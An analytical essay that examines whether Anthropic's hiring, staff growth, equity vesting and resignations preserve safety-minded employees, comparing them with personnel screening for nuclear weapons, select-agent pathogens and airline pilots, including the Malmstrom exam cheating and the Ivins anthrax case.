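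Low pay also selects for people who don't need the money. If satisfaction depends on the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, losing $70,000 is about a quarter as painful for an engineer with another $1 million a year from investments as for one with no other income. So the rich engineer might take the job out of curiosity, while a more committed one with debts and elderly parents turns it down.

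Donation pledges can screen out insincere applicants when pay is high, but only if the pledges are binding and very large. Suppose a job is worth $2 million more than the applicant's best alternative. An insincere applicant would sign a binding pledge to give away $1 million, because they would still come out $1 million ahead, but they would not sign one for $2.5 million. A sincere applicant who values each donated dollar at 60 cents would lose the equivalent of only $1 million by signing the larger pledge, so they would still want the job. A pledge that people can quietly abandon costs them almost nothing, so it is little better than an interview answer.

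Even a binding pledge mostly shows generosity. Someone may give millions to hospitals and still be unwilling to argue with a manager. A pledge might also help in another way, because people who have given away most of their shares have less personal wealth at stake in a safety decision. But if the charity's income depends on the share price, they may still want the price to stay high, and could even feel more justified in wanting this.

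Some applicants have already made a sacrifice on principle, such as resigning from a good job over a safety problem. If they did so before they could have expected a reward from this employer, they probably weren't trying to impress the interviewer. A recruiter can also check the story with people who were there. This evidence becomes weaker once applicants know that employers reward it, because people who were about to leave a job anyway can then say they left on principle. Selecting for past sacrifices also favours applicants who could afford to resign.

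All these signals can also select for conformity. If an applicant's friends admire people who take pay cuts, sign pledges or leave certain companies, their approval makes up for part of the sacrifice. The people who value that approval most would find the signals easiest to send. They may also find it hardest to object when their colleagues want to release a model, so a company that relied on these signals could end up with generous, sincere people who rarely disagree with one another.

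The best of these signals is probably a verified record of having objected to something and lost something by it, ideally against the wishes of friends as well as managers. Few applicants will have such a record, so a company growing as fast as Anthropic could give priority to those who do but could hardly fill most of its jobs with them.

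## Who applies to a safety-minded employer, and who stays?

How many safety-minded people a company employs depends on who applies and who stays, as well as on its screen. If 20 per cent of applicants would halt unsafe work, a weak screen might raise the share among hires to only 26 per cent. If the company's reputation attracted a pool in which 30 per cent would do so, it could beat that figure by hiring at random, and the same screen would raise the share to about 38 per cent. Resignations by safety-minded staff could also undo the gains from hiring.

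### Do organisations fill up with similar people?

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the best-known account of this sorting in *The People Make the Place* (1987). Founders build an organisation around goals that reflect their own personalities. People who like those goals apply (attraction), the organisation picks the ones who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). After enough rounds, the people who remain resemble one another, and in Schneider's view they give the organisation its character.

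If Schneider is right, a company founded by people who worry about AI should keep a worried staff without much effort, and its culture interview is only one of several filters. But the filters also favour people who resemble the founders in other ways. Anthropic's founders worry about advanced AI and also want to build it. Someone who thinks nobody should build it is unlikely to apply, so the applicant pool leaves out some of the people who would be quickest to call a halt. Schneider also warned that people who think alike may fail to notice that circumstances have changed.

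*Personality and Organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) tested the theory on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation had more similar personalities than managers in different ones. This fits the theory, but data from a single point in time can't show what produced the similarity.

The evidence on who leaves is weaker. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) combined 172 studies of how well people match their jobs, colleagues and employers. How well people matched their organisation correlated at −0.35 with intending to quit but only −0.14 with actually quitting. Many people who feel out of place apparently stay anyway, perhaps because they need the salary or have no better job to go to.

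### Experiments on who applies

A job advertisement can change both who applies and how people work once hired. To separate these effects, researchers can vary the advertisement but give everyone they hire the same job on the same terms. Any later difference in their work must then be a selection effect.

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues varied the posters used in a national recruitment drive for community health workers in Zambia. The posters stressed training and career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career posters attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, meaning less motivated to benefit others, but this was true only of the weaker applicants. The most able people who responded to the career posters were as prosocial as anyone else, and they were the ones hired. They then visited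 29 per cent more households than the workers recruited through the community posters, and child malnutrition was 25 per cent lower in the places they served.

In Uganda, the promise of higher earnings did make strongly prosocial people less likely to apply for a job. The development charity BRAC was recruiting village health promoters, a new job whose earnings nobody there knew. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the earnings candidates were led to expect. Those who expected more money thought the job would do less good for the community. BRAC got more applicants and filled more vacancies, but it lost some of the most socially motivated candidates, who tended to stay longer and perform better.

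*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes an experiment in which the Mexican government randomly assigned different salary offers to recruitment sites. Higher salaries attracted applicants with higher IQs and, if anything, a stronger inclination towards public service.

Applicants' prior knowledge of the job may be part of the explanation. In Uganda, the job was new and the pay was one of the few clues to its purpose, while most Mexicans have a fair idea of what a government employee does. Competition for the jobs probably mattered too. The Zambian selection panels could pick from the top of a large pool, where talent and prosociality no longer conflicted, but BRAC could not fill every vacancy and so had less choice.

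Anthropic resembles the Zambian health service in having many applicants and a famous mission. It advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, according to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Because of the resemblance, these salaries need not deter people who care about safety. That could change if its employees' wealth becomes better known than its mission. A student who hears about Anthropic mainly as a place where engineers get rich might draw the same conclusion as the Ugandan villagers.

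### Does a good cause attract good conduct?

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a company, advertised real jobs and told some job seekers that the work was socially beneficial. This message raised the number of applicants by 25 per cent, about as much as a 36 per cent wage increase would have. They used a statistical model to separate the message's effect on who applied from its effect on motivation, and estimated that it attracted people who worked faster and to a higher standard.

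That is encouraging for a company with a safety mission, but productive staff don't necessarily work safely. To study misconduct, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people to do a short job for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021). When the employer gave to a good cause, the number who shirked their main duty rose by a fifth or more. They think the cause was moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad. An engineer at a company known for responsibility might similarly feel that one skipped test hardly matters. But a brief job is very different from a career in AI research, where colleagues would notice persistent shirking.

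The two results are compatible because a good cause can attract better workers and also make the people who work there behave a little worse. A company that judged its mission's effect on staff only by the quality of its applicants would miss the change in behavior.

Finance is an example of an industry that attracts less trustworthy people. Gill, Heinz and colleagues, in *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, measured the trustworthiness of business and economics students with a game in which one player hands over money and another decides how much to return, and later found out where the students took their first jobs. Students who wanted to work in finance were substantially less trustworthy than the others, and employers did not screen them out. Even among them, those who got jobs in finance were less trustworthy than those who ended up elsewhere.

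Nobody has published a comparable study of AI companies, but the finance result suggests that companies can't rely on ordinary hiring to screen out less trustworthy applicants. An AI company that tests only skill might therefore unintentionally employ people who are less trustworthy than its average applicant.

### How growth changed Anthropic's pool

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible and that came to treat AI as a major neglected risk. A high share of applicants from these groups were probably safety-minded already, so the company could have hired many safety-minded people without any screening.

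Those early employees are now a small minority. The company grew from about 940 staff to 5,300 in the 21 months to September 2026, so at least 82 per cent of its staff joined in that period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months. This is not a company figure, but it is plausible. Assuming hardly anyone left, the headcount figures imply a median of about eight months if the company grew by a steady percentage, or about 13 if it added the same number of people each month.

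Such fast growth can lower the share of safety-minded staff even if nobody resigns. Suppose 60 per cent of the original 940 would halt unsafe work, compared with 26 per cent of later recruits. The company-wide share would then be 32 per cent. Schneider's third step, attrition, has had little time to counteract this, because most of the people who might not fit joined recently.

The mix of jobs has also changed. The company's workforce report, described in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, shows that technical staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent of employees in a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Fore reported that of more than 600 jobs open around the start of November 2026, about 120 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Salespeople are less likely than researchers to have spent years in the AI safety community before they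 applied, though they may care about safety just as much.

The share of junior people among technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent, as the company needed fewer beginners to write code. This could make screening easier, because experienced applicants have a longer record for recruiters to check.

This could explain Dario Amodei's reported doubt about why newer employees join, but the report of that doubt rests on a single unnamed source who spoke to Mills. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, though people who have left may be more critical than those who stayed. The company also warns in its stock-market filing that losing its culture could harm the business, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders*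 (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the culture is fading.

Mills also reported that Anthropic does not negotiate its job offers. This probably puts off very few of the applicants who care most about money, since even the first offer could make someone a millionaire.

### Moves between AI companies

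Anthropic has been good at attracting engineers from its rivals. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports figures that the venture capital firm SignalFire published in May 2025. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to one.

If these ratios count moves, differences in company size explain part of them. Suppose one company has 1,000 engineers and another has 250, and 4 per cent of each group moves to the other in a year. Forty engineers leave the larger company for the smaller one and ten go the other way, a ratio of four to one, although engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch. SignalFire said it expected some of the imbalance, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team, but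 it still found the scale striking.

The ratios also don't show why people moved. Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, credited Anthropic's unusual mission and culture, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that an employer's appeal is partly cyclical, and that people want to work for whichever company has the best model. An engineer who liked using Claude to write code had a good reason to join Anthropic, even with no view about AI risk.

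Amodei tries to use hiring to influence other companies. When someone accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Fore reported that he said at a 2024 conference that a rival "gets really sick of it" after five such messages and soon has a team doing the same thing.

This could work even if the recruits are exaggerating, since the rival only needs to believe that it is losing people. But the rival can't easily tell a sincere explanation from one the new employer requested. If rivals do copy the practice, Anthropic will lose part of what attracted safety-minded applicants, and they will spread out more evenly across the industry, which Amodei would presumably count as a success.

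### Why staying does not show commitment

SignalFire also found that 80 per cent of people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 78 per cent for Google DeepMind, 67 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Meta.

Anthropic was small in those years, so its lead over DeepMind may be due to chance. If SignalFire's figure covered 150 people, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. SignalFire's other figures make Anthropic's lead over OpenAI look modest too. Mint reported that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, which means Anthropic lost about 37 for every 100 it hired and OpenAI lost about 46.

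More importantly, people had money at stake. Technology companies usually pay staff partly in shares or options that vest, meaning employees earn the right to them gradually. Someone who resigns normally loses whatever has not vested. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, Anthropic's outstanding stock options at the end of June 2026 were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and $50.1 billion of that had vested. The remaining $48.1 billion averages about $9 million per employee. Actual amounts must vary enormously, but many people would clearly give up a fortune by resigning.

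High retention can be weak evidence that staff care about safety. Suppose half the staff are committed to safety. Over a year, 95 per cent of them stay, and so do 90 per cent of the others, who want their shares to vest. Total retention is above 92 per cent, but the committed share of the staff has risen only from 50 to 51 per cent.

A share buyback in 2025 may have had a similar effect. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that Anthropic let current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. Anyone who expected such a rule had a reason to stay for two years, which is when SignalFire checked whether people were still there. It isn't publicly known how many people expected it.

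Refusing a better offer would be stronger evidence of commitment. In 2025, Meta tried to recruit Anthropic's engineers with very large pay packages. Amodei said that some of them would not talk to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and that Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought, "alignment with the mission". At least two engineers did leave for Meta, where both had previously worked for years. But those who stayed owned part of a company whose valuation had risen from $61.5 billion in March to about $170 billion that summer. A purely selfish engineer who expected the valuation to keep rising might also have turned Meta down.

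The flotation in November 2026 changed these incentives unevenly. Fore reported that an estimated 598 employees other than the founders, or about one in nine, had stakes worth at least $100 million. Many of them must have joined early and can now leave without worrying about money. Newer employees received their stock at much higher prices, as Kedrosky pointed out, and most of it has probably not vested. Limits on selling shares give employees little extra reason to stay, because they also apply to former staff, who keep their vested shares. The financial pressure to stay is therefore probably weakest for people who came from the AI safety community and strongest for those whose motives Amodei reportedly doubts.

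### Leaving over safety

Resigning over safety is a better sign of concern than staying, especially when the employee gives up money by leaving. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and quit the AI industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested. On the day of the flotation, he spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters.

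Since every candidate has a culture interview, Coxon presumably passed one. In one sense, his resignation counts in the interview's favour, because Anthropic had hired somebody who would give up money for safety. But he can no longer object from inside the company. State of AI reported that Anthropic's alignment science lead, who runs research on making models behave as intended, agreed with him the following day. The lead can still argue internally if he stays. Two cases are too few to show whether concerned people usually leave or stay.

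In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had jointly led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, had left in April because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and believed this would cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Piper (2024), in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed that OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away even vested shares. The company then dropped the threat and released former staff from the ban on criticism.

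Kokotajlo later estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024, Fortune). At the company-wide rate SignalFire found, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. Losing 14 suggests that safety staff left much faster than others. But the estimate comes from a critic who had already left, and when a company closes a team, some people leave because their jobs no longer exist.

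Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders had earlier left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, although some of these employees said that personal conflicts also played a part. Such moves concentrate safety-minded people in fewer companies without changing their number in the industry, and the companies they leave may become less careful.

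### Do exits drain a company of its most concerned staff?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when people are unhappy with an organisation, those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave. They are also the people who would have complained most effectively if they had stayed, so their departure relieves the organisation of pressure to improve.

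Some employees who object have little choice about whether they stay. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. The risk to objectors may be smaller at an AI company, because disputes about a model's safety, unlike fraud, usually don't involve a crime.

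Even a moderate difference in departure rates can cancel the effect of a weak screen within a few years. In a hypothetical company, 26 per cent of employees would halt unsafe work, compared with 20 per cent if it had no screen. Each year, 15 per cent of the employees who would halt unsafe work leave, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. The company replaces everyone who leaves and uses the same screen, so 26 per cent of the replacements would halt unsafe work. The share in the company falls below 20 per cent within four years and is about 18 per cent after five.

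Headcounts may understate the loss if the people who leave are those who would have objected first. But a public resignation can also make the remaining staff more willing to object, or embarrass managers into changing something. Some safety-minded people leave for reasons other than disagreement, and the company still loses their judgement. An early employee with $100 million, for example, may want to fund research or spend time with their children.

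The loss could also affect formal votes at Anthropic. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of employee shares that carries votes on a few matters. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and employees and founders together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. It is unknown whether the staff with the most votes are also the most worried about safety.

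A company could find out whether it is losing the staff most concerned about safety by comparing departure rates between people with high and low interview scores, or between people who have and have not formally objected to something. It would have to compare people in similar jobs who joined at about the same time and had similar amounts of unvested stock. If the most concerned people leave no faster than their colleagues, the company has little reason to worry. If they leave faster, independent interviewers could help to show whether safety was the reason, since few people are frank with an employer that might have to give them a reference.

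Share vesting dates would provide another test. If unhappy employees are staying for the money, resignations should jump just after large amounts vest. A jump among people who had raised safety concerns would mean that the earlier retention figures included unhappy employees who were staying for their shares.

Companies often report regrettable attrition, which counts only the departures of people they wanted to keep. Even a rate of 1 per cent a year would be weak evidence that safety-minded staff were staying. At a company of 5,300 people, that would be 53 departures a year, which could include much of a small safety team. The rate would also exclude anyone whose manager was glad to see them go, possibly including those who objected most.

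## What has screening achieved in nuclear, pathogen and aviation work?

The US armed forces have vetted the people who handle nuclear weapons for decades, and laboratories vet the scientists who work with anthrax. Many of these employers use a reliability programme, a formal scheme that vets people before they handle dangerous material and monitors them afterwards. Most of these programmes try to keep out the few people who might steal, sabotage or break down, while an AI company wants most of its staff to put safety first. But the programmes have existed for much longer than any AI company's interview process, and some of their failures are on public record.

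### How nuclear employers vet staff

All branches of the US military with nuclear duties use the Personnel Reliability Program. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), it exists to ensure the safety and security of the nuclear deterrent. Such programmes may include background investigations, psychological evaluations, lie-detector tests, drug tests and credit checks, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government.

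Vetting continues after certification. *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) quotes an Air Force colonel as saying that commanders constantly assess their people and that the standards apply off duty too. Someone who loses certification can ask for it back if the reason they lost it no longer applies, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

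The Energy Department has a similar scheme for people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials and nuclear explosive devices. Its *Human Reliability Program* (2004) formed the scheme by merging two older ones, and its *Human Reliability Program* (2018) updated it. One of the older schemes required a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review, at the start and every year after that.

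Commercial nuclear power plants follow a separate federal rule, 10 CFR 73.56. It requires operators to assess people psychologically before giving them unescorted access, and to have staff watch for and report worrying behaviour. One common test is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire used to check for signs of mental disorder.

Recent figures on how many people these three schemes reject or remove are hard to find, and evidence that the schemes prevent harm is thin. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated without authorisation, but the weapons also have locks, guards and rules that stop anyone from handling them alone, so nobody can tell how much vetting contributed.

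Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This doesn't show how often screening fails, because nobody can count the would-be thieves it turned away, and some of the insiders may never have faced a serious check. But in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan says that organisations often wrongly assume that background checks solve the problem.

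### Cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that officers responsible for launching nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. They needed certification under the Personnel Reliability Program to do this job. Lowther, who served on a team that investigated morale in the missile force, writes in *A year later* (2015) that investigators looking into drug use had found test material on the officers' phones.

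The cheating eventually implicated about half of the base's launch officers, as Harper (2014), in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*, reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up* put the number at 100, nine of whom were implicated by allegations that investigators could not substantiate. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the inquiry's breakdown of 79 officers whose behaviour it found unacceptable:

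| What the officers did | Number |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

Continuing observation should have caught the cheating, because dozens of certified officers knew about it and commanders were responsible for assessing them constantly. Yet the inquiry said the cheating might have stayed hidden without a drug investigation that began in California, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. PBS reported that three of the four junior officers at the centre of the cheating were also accused of illegal drug activity. Drug use is one of the main things reliability programmes test for.

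The inquiry put much of the blame on leaders. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force secretary, said officers felt they had to score 100 because commanders used the results to decide promotions. This gave even officers who could have passed honestly a reason to cheat. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who announced the findings, called the attempt to eliminate all human error "unrealistic", according to ABC News' *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal* (2014). The Air Force replaced numbered scores with pass or fail and put more emphasis on field evaluations.

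New officers may also have copied older ones. In the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the retired officer Tony Carr notes that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants. He thought they had probably adopted the standards they found when they arrived, and that those standards predated the current commanders. The Air Force removed nine mid-level commanders and let the colonel in charge of the base's missile wing resign. The inquiry had also found fault higher up, but the Air Force punished nobody at that level.

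The scandal shows that people who have passed a strict screen can still be dishonest in large numbers when their colleagues are and their managers reward the results. An AI company that promoted engineers for perfect scores on safety tests could create the same temptation, however carefully it had interviewed them. The scandal doesn't show that the reliability programme failed at its main job, since nobody misused a missile. Unvetted launch officers might also have cheated more, but there were none to compare with.

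Decertifying the suspects also increased their colleagues' workload from eight shifts a month to ten, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*. That gives a commander who doubts an officer a reason to delay decertification. The extra shifts can also tire crews, which is a safety risk.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

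In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died of an apparently intentional overdose in July 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him.

The case against Ivins never went to trial. Officials acknowledged that it was circumstantial, and a scientific review did not support one of the Justice Department's claims about the mailer's technical skill, Arab News reported. If Ivins was innocent, better screening of him would not have stopped the letters, but his file would still show how the screening worked.

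A panel that a federal court authorised in 2009 studied that file, including his psychiatric records. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press report, describes the findings. Ivins had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980, and the panel said this history would have disqualified him from the clearance he needed to work with anthrax. He left it off his annual medical forms but named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed several waivers of his medical privacy.

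The Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks. In his last months at the laboratory, he once had a black eye after falling while drunk, and many colleagues saw that his condition was getting worse but didn't report it. The Army took away his access to the strain used in the attacks only after the FBI raided his house.

On this account, the screen failed because nobody followed up on information already in its files. A better questionnaire would have added little, since Ivins was willing to leave things out, but one conversation with the psychiatrist might have been enough. Similarly, an AI company's calls to an applicant's former colleagues are useful only if somebody asks hard questions and acts on the answers.

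The panel's findings warrant caution because it knew whom the FBI blamed before it read the records, which makes old warning signs look clearer than they were. Its chairman had also advised the FBI on the case, and an article in The Hospitalist objected to psychiatrists combining these roles because of the risk of bias. None of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

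A rule that excluded everyone with a psychiatric history would exclude many harmless scientists. It could also make a laboratory less safe if staff avoided treatment to keep their jobs.

### What the 2009 reviews recommended

The Ivins case led the government to ask whether it should screen scientists more strictly. Anyone who wanted to work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins officially listed as dangerous, already had to pass a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI searches databases for criminal convictions, terrorist ties and other disqualifying facts.

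The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports that the assessment had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6 per cent. Fifty-eight people appealed and 22 of them won. Appeals could only correct factual errors, and most of those rejected never appealed, so at least 11 per cent of the rejections seem to have been based on wrong information.

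NSABB took the low rejection rate as a sign that laboratories were already keeping unsuitable people out or that the check was deterring them. The National Research Council pointed out that the check might instead be too lenient. The Council's view is sounder, because a rejection rate is uninformative unless we know how many dangerous people applied.

NSABB also listed the traits it would want in these scientists, including emotional stability, sound judgement and a positive attitude towards safety measures. The last is close to what an AI company's safety screen looks for. The board thought the list was reasonable but found some of the traits extremely hard to measure objectively, and it was unsure whether they predicted who would pose a threat.

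The board also doubted the usual screening tests. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but the board thought identifying malicious intent was extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. It considered credit checks "essentially meaningless" because staff ranged from indebted students to tenured professors. The National Research Council found no research linking integrity tests to the kinds of misconduct that worry security agencies. It concluded that no single test could screen out every potential terrorist.

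NSABB and the National Research Council both recommended relying more on management and colleagues. NSABB advised against a mandatory national reliability programme, partly because talented young researchers might choose fields with fewer restrictions. It wanted laboratories to phone applicants' previous employers instead of relying on letters of reference, and to make it easier for staff to report worrying behaviour. The National Research Council called for training and for a culture in which people watch out for one another.

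NSABB held these recommendations to a lower standard of evidence than the tests. It rejected formal assessments because there was little evidence that they worked, but endorsed engaged leadership mainly because many of the people it consulted said it was effective. The lower standard is partly defensible, because better management is cheaper and has other benefits. But the report doesn't show that laboratories with attentive leaders have fewer insider attacks, and this would be very hard to show because attacks are so rare.

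The government later tightened the rules for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, which include anthrax. Since 2013, laboratories that hold these agents have had to assess people's suitability before granting access and continue to assess it afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report problems with themselves or their colleagues. Federal approval now lasts three years instead of five. Each laboratory largely decides how to judge suitability, so the same scientist might pass at one and fail at another.

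### Do pilots' attitudes predict incidents?

The National Research Council reported in 2009 that US airlines check pilots' criminal and driving records, previous employment, and drug and alcohol tests. NSABB adds that psychological tests are a routine part of hiring. Like the nuclear schemes, these checks are mostly used to find reasons to reject applicants, and figures for how many pilots are rejected are not readily available.

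Aviation researchers have also asked whether safety attitudes are related to incidents, a question closer to the one an AI company faces. The Federal Aviation Administration's pilot training describes five hazardous attitudes: resentment of authority, a wish to show off, a feeling of invulnerability, impulsiveness and resignation. David Hunter, a psychologist who worked for the agency, developed questionnaires in which pilots rate their agreement with statements. These questionnaires measured the attitudes better than the agency's own exercise did.

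*Predicting Pilots Risk Taking Behaviour* (Molesworth and Chang, 2021) reports that in one of Hunter's studies, pilots who were more confident in their own skill had been involved in more incidents, with a correlation of 0.208. This is about as strong as the link between moral identity and moral behaviour.

Hunter relied on pilots' own reports of incidents, and self-reports tend to inflate such correlations. Pilots who fly a lot may also be more confident and have more chances to get into trouble. But surveys leave out pilots who died because of overconfidence, which could make the link look weaker than it is.

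The correlation also doesn't show whether the attitude or the behaviour came first. Molesworth and Chang note that attitudes may influence behaviour, behaviour may change attitudes, or each may reinforce the other. A pilot who lands safely after flying into bad weather may conclude they are very skilled. A questionnaire given after the flight would then show overconfidence that might not have been there at hiring.

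In another study, Hunter separated how well pilots perceive risk from how much risk they are willing to tolerate. Perception had a small but significant correlation with self-reported hazardous events, while tolerance had no significant correlation. He suggested that safer pilots differ from less safe ones more in their skill at recognising danger than in their personality. If the same is true of AI researchers, a company would learn more by showing applicants some test results and asking what could go wrong than by asking how much they would sacrifice for safety.

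*The link between attitude, risk perception, experience and behaviour*, an Australian study of non-airline pilots, used questionnaires and also observed how pilots flew in a simulated high-risk situation. It found that older and more experienced pilots were less self-confident but no better at perceiving risk. In Hunter's American research, experience was related to both self-confidence and risk perception. A scoring key that worked in one country might therefore mislead an employer in the other.

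None of this shows that rejecting pilots for bad attitudes would prevent crashes. The questionnaires are used mainly for training and self-awareness, and job applicants would have more reason to fake their answers.

### Why an accurate test flags mostly harmless people

Screening for a few dangerous people has a problem that better questions can't easily fix. The National Research Council illustrates it with an example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a lie-detector test with an accuracy index of 0.90. Such a test would rank a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten, which is much better than most hiring tests.

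If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, it also flags 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of the people flagged is a spy. If they raise the threshold for flagging someone until only about 40 loyal employees are flagged, eight of the ten spies pass. The higher threshold classifies over 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but declaring everyone loyal would be correct for 99.9 per cent.

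Let d be the share of people who are dangerous, s the share of dangerous people the test flags, and f the share of harmless people it flags. Then:

share of flagged people who are dangerous = d·s / (d·s + (1 − d)·f)

In the example, d is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16, so 0.5 per cent of the people flagged are spies. To raise that share to half while still catching eight spies, the test could flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees, which would require a false-alarm rate one two-hundredth as high.

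The same test would be much more useful if the people it looked for were common. Suppose it could detect carelessness equally well, and that 2,000 of the 10,000 employees were careless:

| | 10 spies | 2,000 careless employees |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 8 | 1,600 |
| Flagged wrongly | 1,598 | 1,280 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.5% | 56% |

Further checks can reduce false alarms. If a second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, giving it to everyone the first test flagged would leave about six spies and 256 loyal employees under suspicion. But two tests that rely on people's own answers are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because a good liar may fool both.

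Rare events also provide little data to learn from. In an analysis of American spies cited by the National Research Council, money was the only motive for 74 per cent of those who began in the 1980s, but for just one who began in 1990 or later. An agency that designed its screening around debt in 1989 would have been looking for the wrong thing a few years later.

Proving that a screen works is equally hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 causes a serious incident each year and a screen halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 470,000 years of work by screened staff and as many by unscreened staff. Even if all 31,349 people in the pathogen figures had worked for 15 years, that would be only half the data needed. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that these schemes are useless, and a record with few serious incidents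 doesn't prove that they work.

### Deterrence and continuing observation

Defenders of these schemes argue that even an inaccurate test can help. According to the National Research Council, lie detectors may discourage risky people from applying and make employees more likely to confess, which might be why some agencies still use them. A test's rejection rate could understate its value because it doesn't count the people the test scares away.

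Screening is most likely to deter applicants who expect it to uncover something. A person with a criminal conviction may not apply to a laboratory if they know that the FBI will check. Someone who cares little about AI risk has much less to fear from a culture interview, because no database records that attitude. A strict screen can also deter good scientists who dislike being treated as suspects, as NSABB feared.

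Relying on deterrence is risky if it leads an employer to drop other protections. SIOP, the personnel psychologists' society, has warned that a company might introduce an integrity test, remove its security cameras and have more theft as a result. An AI company could make a similar mistake by assuming that carefully chosen staff need fewer checks on who can copy a model.

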